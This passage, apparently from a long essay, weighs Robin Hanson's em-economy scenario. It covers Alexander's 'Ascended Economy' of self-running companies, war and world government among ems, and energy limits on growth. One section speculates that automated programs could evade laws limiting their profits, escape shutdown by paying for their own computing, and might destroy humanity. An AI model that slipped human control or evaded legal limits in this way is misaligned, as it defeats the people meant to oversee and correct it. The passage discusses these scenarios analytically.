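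He thinks it could fail by accident if every layer served the next one slightly badly. If each layer directed 99 percent of its effort to what the next one really wanted, only 37 percent would reach people after a hundred layers. At 95 percent per layer, less than 1 percent would. These percentages are made up, but they show how an economy could become nearly useless to its owners without any company behaving very strangely.

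Alexander also imagines a philanthropist who creates an automated charity to support mathematics. He argues that if it held 0.1 percent of the world's wealth, it would have only that much influence. But its share could grow if it reinvested everything while humans spent part of their returns. If human wealth grew a tenth more slowly, the charity would need about 100 doublings to own as much as everyone else. An em era of 10 or 20 doublings would be too short. In an era when the economy doubled every few hours, the charity could reach that point within weeks, if the era lasted long enough.

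These companies would be hard to control. Alexander gives the example of a ride-sharing program that pays for its own computing in cryptocurrency, so a government would have no company to shut down. More capable programs might find ways around any law that limited their profits, and Alexander thinks they might destroy humanity if other automated companies could replace the human investors. He doesn't expect the Ascended Economy to happen, because he thinks an intelligence explosion in a laboratory would probably come first. He offers it as the likely result of Hanson's other assumptions if the workers aren't human-like.

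Sandberg takes the idea seriously and thinks such an economy could be "a far more powerful and terrifying force" than a crowded world of poor ems. He connects it with Bostrom's essay "The future of human evolution", in which whatever makes humanity valuable disappears, but admits that nobody has good tools for analysing such a future. Alexander himself is less certain that it would be terrible. He could consider the economy morally neutral if it had no conscious minds and left humans alone to live on their investments.

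How bad an unconscious economy would be depends partly on what it prevents. One on a distant planet might harm no one. But if it replaced a world of ems who enjoyed their lives, or used resources that people needed, that loss would be just as bad even though the economy itself felt nothing.

Hanson answers, as he does about trimming ems, that human traits last because they are useful. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, he uses Alexander as an example, since Alexander has a demanding job and still finds time to write long, careful essays. Hanson doubts that drugs to stop Alexander's mind from wandering would make him more productive overall, and thinks many copies of him, much as he is, would be in demand in an em economy. He accuses Alexander of finding value only in leisure, although most of the people we admire work very hard.

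This argument is persuasive about the first ems, whose makers can't redesign them, but weaker for software AI. A programmer might be able to make a machine notice unexpected problems without making it daydream, and has no obvious need to make two machines fall in love so that they cooperate. Software AI might therefore keep the useful functions without the experiences that people care about.

Hanson limits his argument to the early em era and says he offers no long-term assurances. Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson expects artificial life to take over the Earth eventually, with rulers very unlike us. So Hanson and Alexander disagree less about the distant future than about how long human traits would last and how much to regret their loss.

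### War, collapse and world government

An em era could also end without software AI, and war is the simplest way. Hanson thinks poverty would make ems more likely to fight, but their age would make them less likely to. Big cities should mean fewer small wars but more big ones. Ems with backup copies needn't fear death as much as humans do, but they would still fear the destruction of everything they owned.

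They would also be easy targets. Hanson told Klein that ems would gather in a few very dense cities, so a small number of nuclear weapons might destroy most of the economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds drone swarms, nanotechnology and bioweapons to the possible dangers. Bioweapons would be of little use against ems but could kill the humans who owned their hardware.

Even an enormous war might only interrupt the era. If it destroyed 99.9 percent of the economy but left a working sample of every industry, the economy could recover in ten months by doubling every month. Hanson expects ems to save copies of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so skilled workers could survive in archives far from the cities. But chip factories can't be restored from backups, so if the war destroyed all of them, the survivors might first have to rebuild the industry that made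 ems possible.

One of Alexander's readers wondered what would happen to humans if em civilisation collapsed. Humans would remember life before ems, which would have ended only a year or two earlier, but they might not understand or control the machines left behind. They would also have to restart farms and power stations before they ran out of food, which would be much harder if ems had replaced most of the old equipment.

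A world government might end the era more peacefully by stopping growth. Hanson thinks powerful rulers would be more practical among ems than among humans, because a ruler could run faster than her subjects and give the most trusted jobs to copies of herself. She could also reassure sceptics with what he calls a safe. If she couldn't reveal a military secret that explained a decision, she and a critic could each put a short-lived copy of themselves into a sealed system. The copies would discuss the secret, and only a single yes or no would come out. The critic would learn whether he would agree with the decision without learning the secret.

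Stopping growth for a year would still be difficult, since typical ems would experience it as a thousand years. If the government had only a 1 percent chance of losing control in each subjective century, it would have about a 90 percent chance of keeping control for a calendar year, but only about a one in 23,000 chance of keeping it for a calendar century. Making everyone run at human speed would help, because a calendar century would then contain only one subjective century. A government that wanted to stop growth might therefore begin by limiting how fast ems could think.

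### How much energy is available?

If neither war nor government stopped growth, the supply of energy eventually would. At Earth's distance from the sun, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre, or about 174,000 terawatts (trillion watts) over the whole disc that the Earth presents to the sun. That is nearly 9,000 times the roughly 20 terawatts humans use, which leaves room for energy use to double about 13 times.

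That figure includes light that clouds reflect and air absorbs. About half reaches the ground. The table compares these limits with the sun's whole output and shows how much more the economy would have to produce from each unit of energy to double 20 times.

| Energy source | Times present human use | Doublings available | Efficiency gain needed for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches the ground | 4,500 | 12 | 230-fold |
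| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 9,000 | 13 | 120-fold |
| The sun's whole output | 20 trillion | 44 | None |

The sunlight that reaches the Earth could support Hanson's usual seven to ten doublings, but not his longer case of 20. If the em economy used up ten doublings, the era after it would have only three left. An economy that doubled every two to 32 hours would use those up in six hours to four days. To double as many times as earlier eras did, it would have to get far more out of each unit of energy or leave the planet.

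The calculation assumes that the em era begins at today's level of energy use. If human energy use first grew by 2 percent a year for a century, nearly three of the 13 doublings would be used up before the em era began.

Nuclear power wouldn't help for long, because all the energy people use ends up as heat. If reactors produced as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, the planet would have to radiate twice as much. Its average temperature would rise from about 15 °C to nearly 70 °C, ignoring any change in clouds or the atmosphere. Ems might cope with that, but humans would not. At today's efficiency, reactors would reach that output before the 13th doubling.

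Humans would get little warning from rising energy use. Six months before an economy that doubled monthly took all the Earth's sunlight, it would be using less than 2 percent. A month before, it would be using half, and there would be a serious shortage of farmland.

The em economy therefore needs much better computers, perhaps from the beginning. djbinder estimates that a human-speed em would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips. At about 700 watts a chip, ten billion ems would use power equal to 40 to 160 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Hanson expects an em to use much less energy than a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. If he is right, ten billion ems would use less than 1 percent of the energy humans use now. The hardware is so uncertain that these estimates of power per em differ by a factor of at least 350,000, or 18 doublings.

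Hanson argues for low-energy hardware in *A Future Of Pipes*. A computer must give off a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit, when it erases a bit of information. He expected the energy per operation to fall to that limit around 2035. According to Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits*, current chips still give off a few thousand times as much. Closing a 3,000-fold gap would take about 23 years if efficiency doubled every two years, so his date now looks early. But closing it would let computing double more than 11 times with no increase in energy.

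Computers could go below the limit by not erasing information. In the 1970s, Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a machine can reverse its intermediate steps instead of throwing the results away. Such a reversible computer gives off less heat the more slowly it runs, a relationship that Hannah Earley has calculated precisely (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Running the chips slowly and using more of them to compensate still saves energy overall. This approach suits brains because they do many things at once.

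More chips cost more money, however. Hanson gives the cost of each calculation as

*p*/*s* + *q* × *s*

where *s* is the speed of a processor, *p* is the cost of owning it for a given time, and *q* reflects the cost of energy and cooling. At high speeds energy dominates the cost, and at low speeds hardware does. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, so an em's owner would spend half the budget on hardware and half on energy and cooling.

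At that point, the best speed is the square root of *p*/*q*, and the energy for each calculation falls in proportion to the speed. To use 120 times less energy, the owner would have to run processors 120 times slower and buy 120 times as many. This would be worth doing only if hardware became about 14,000 times cheaper relative to energy. A shortage of sunlight would help bring about that change by raising the price of energy. So large savings are possible, but they depend on cheap chips and on materials to make them. They also apply only to the energy that computers use, and not to equipment such as steel furnaces, which can't be made reversible in this way.

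Hanson also argues that heat needn't limit the size of em cities. Branching pipes could carry cool water to every part of a city and hot water away. They would fill about half its volume, and each time the city doubled in size, they would need only the same small extra share. But the pipes would only move heat out of the city, not off the planet.

Most of the sun's light misses the Earth, so an economy that spread through the solar system could keep growing for much longer. Hanson expects fast ems to avoid space travel because physical journeys would seem so slow. One of Alexander's readers points out that ems could travel to Mars as laser signals, which typical ems would experience as a trip of a week or two. But somebody would first have to send computers there by rocket. A seven-month flight would last nearly 600 subjective years for the same ems, and an economy that doubled every month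 would grow 128-fold on Earth during the flight.
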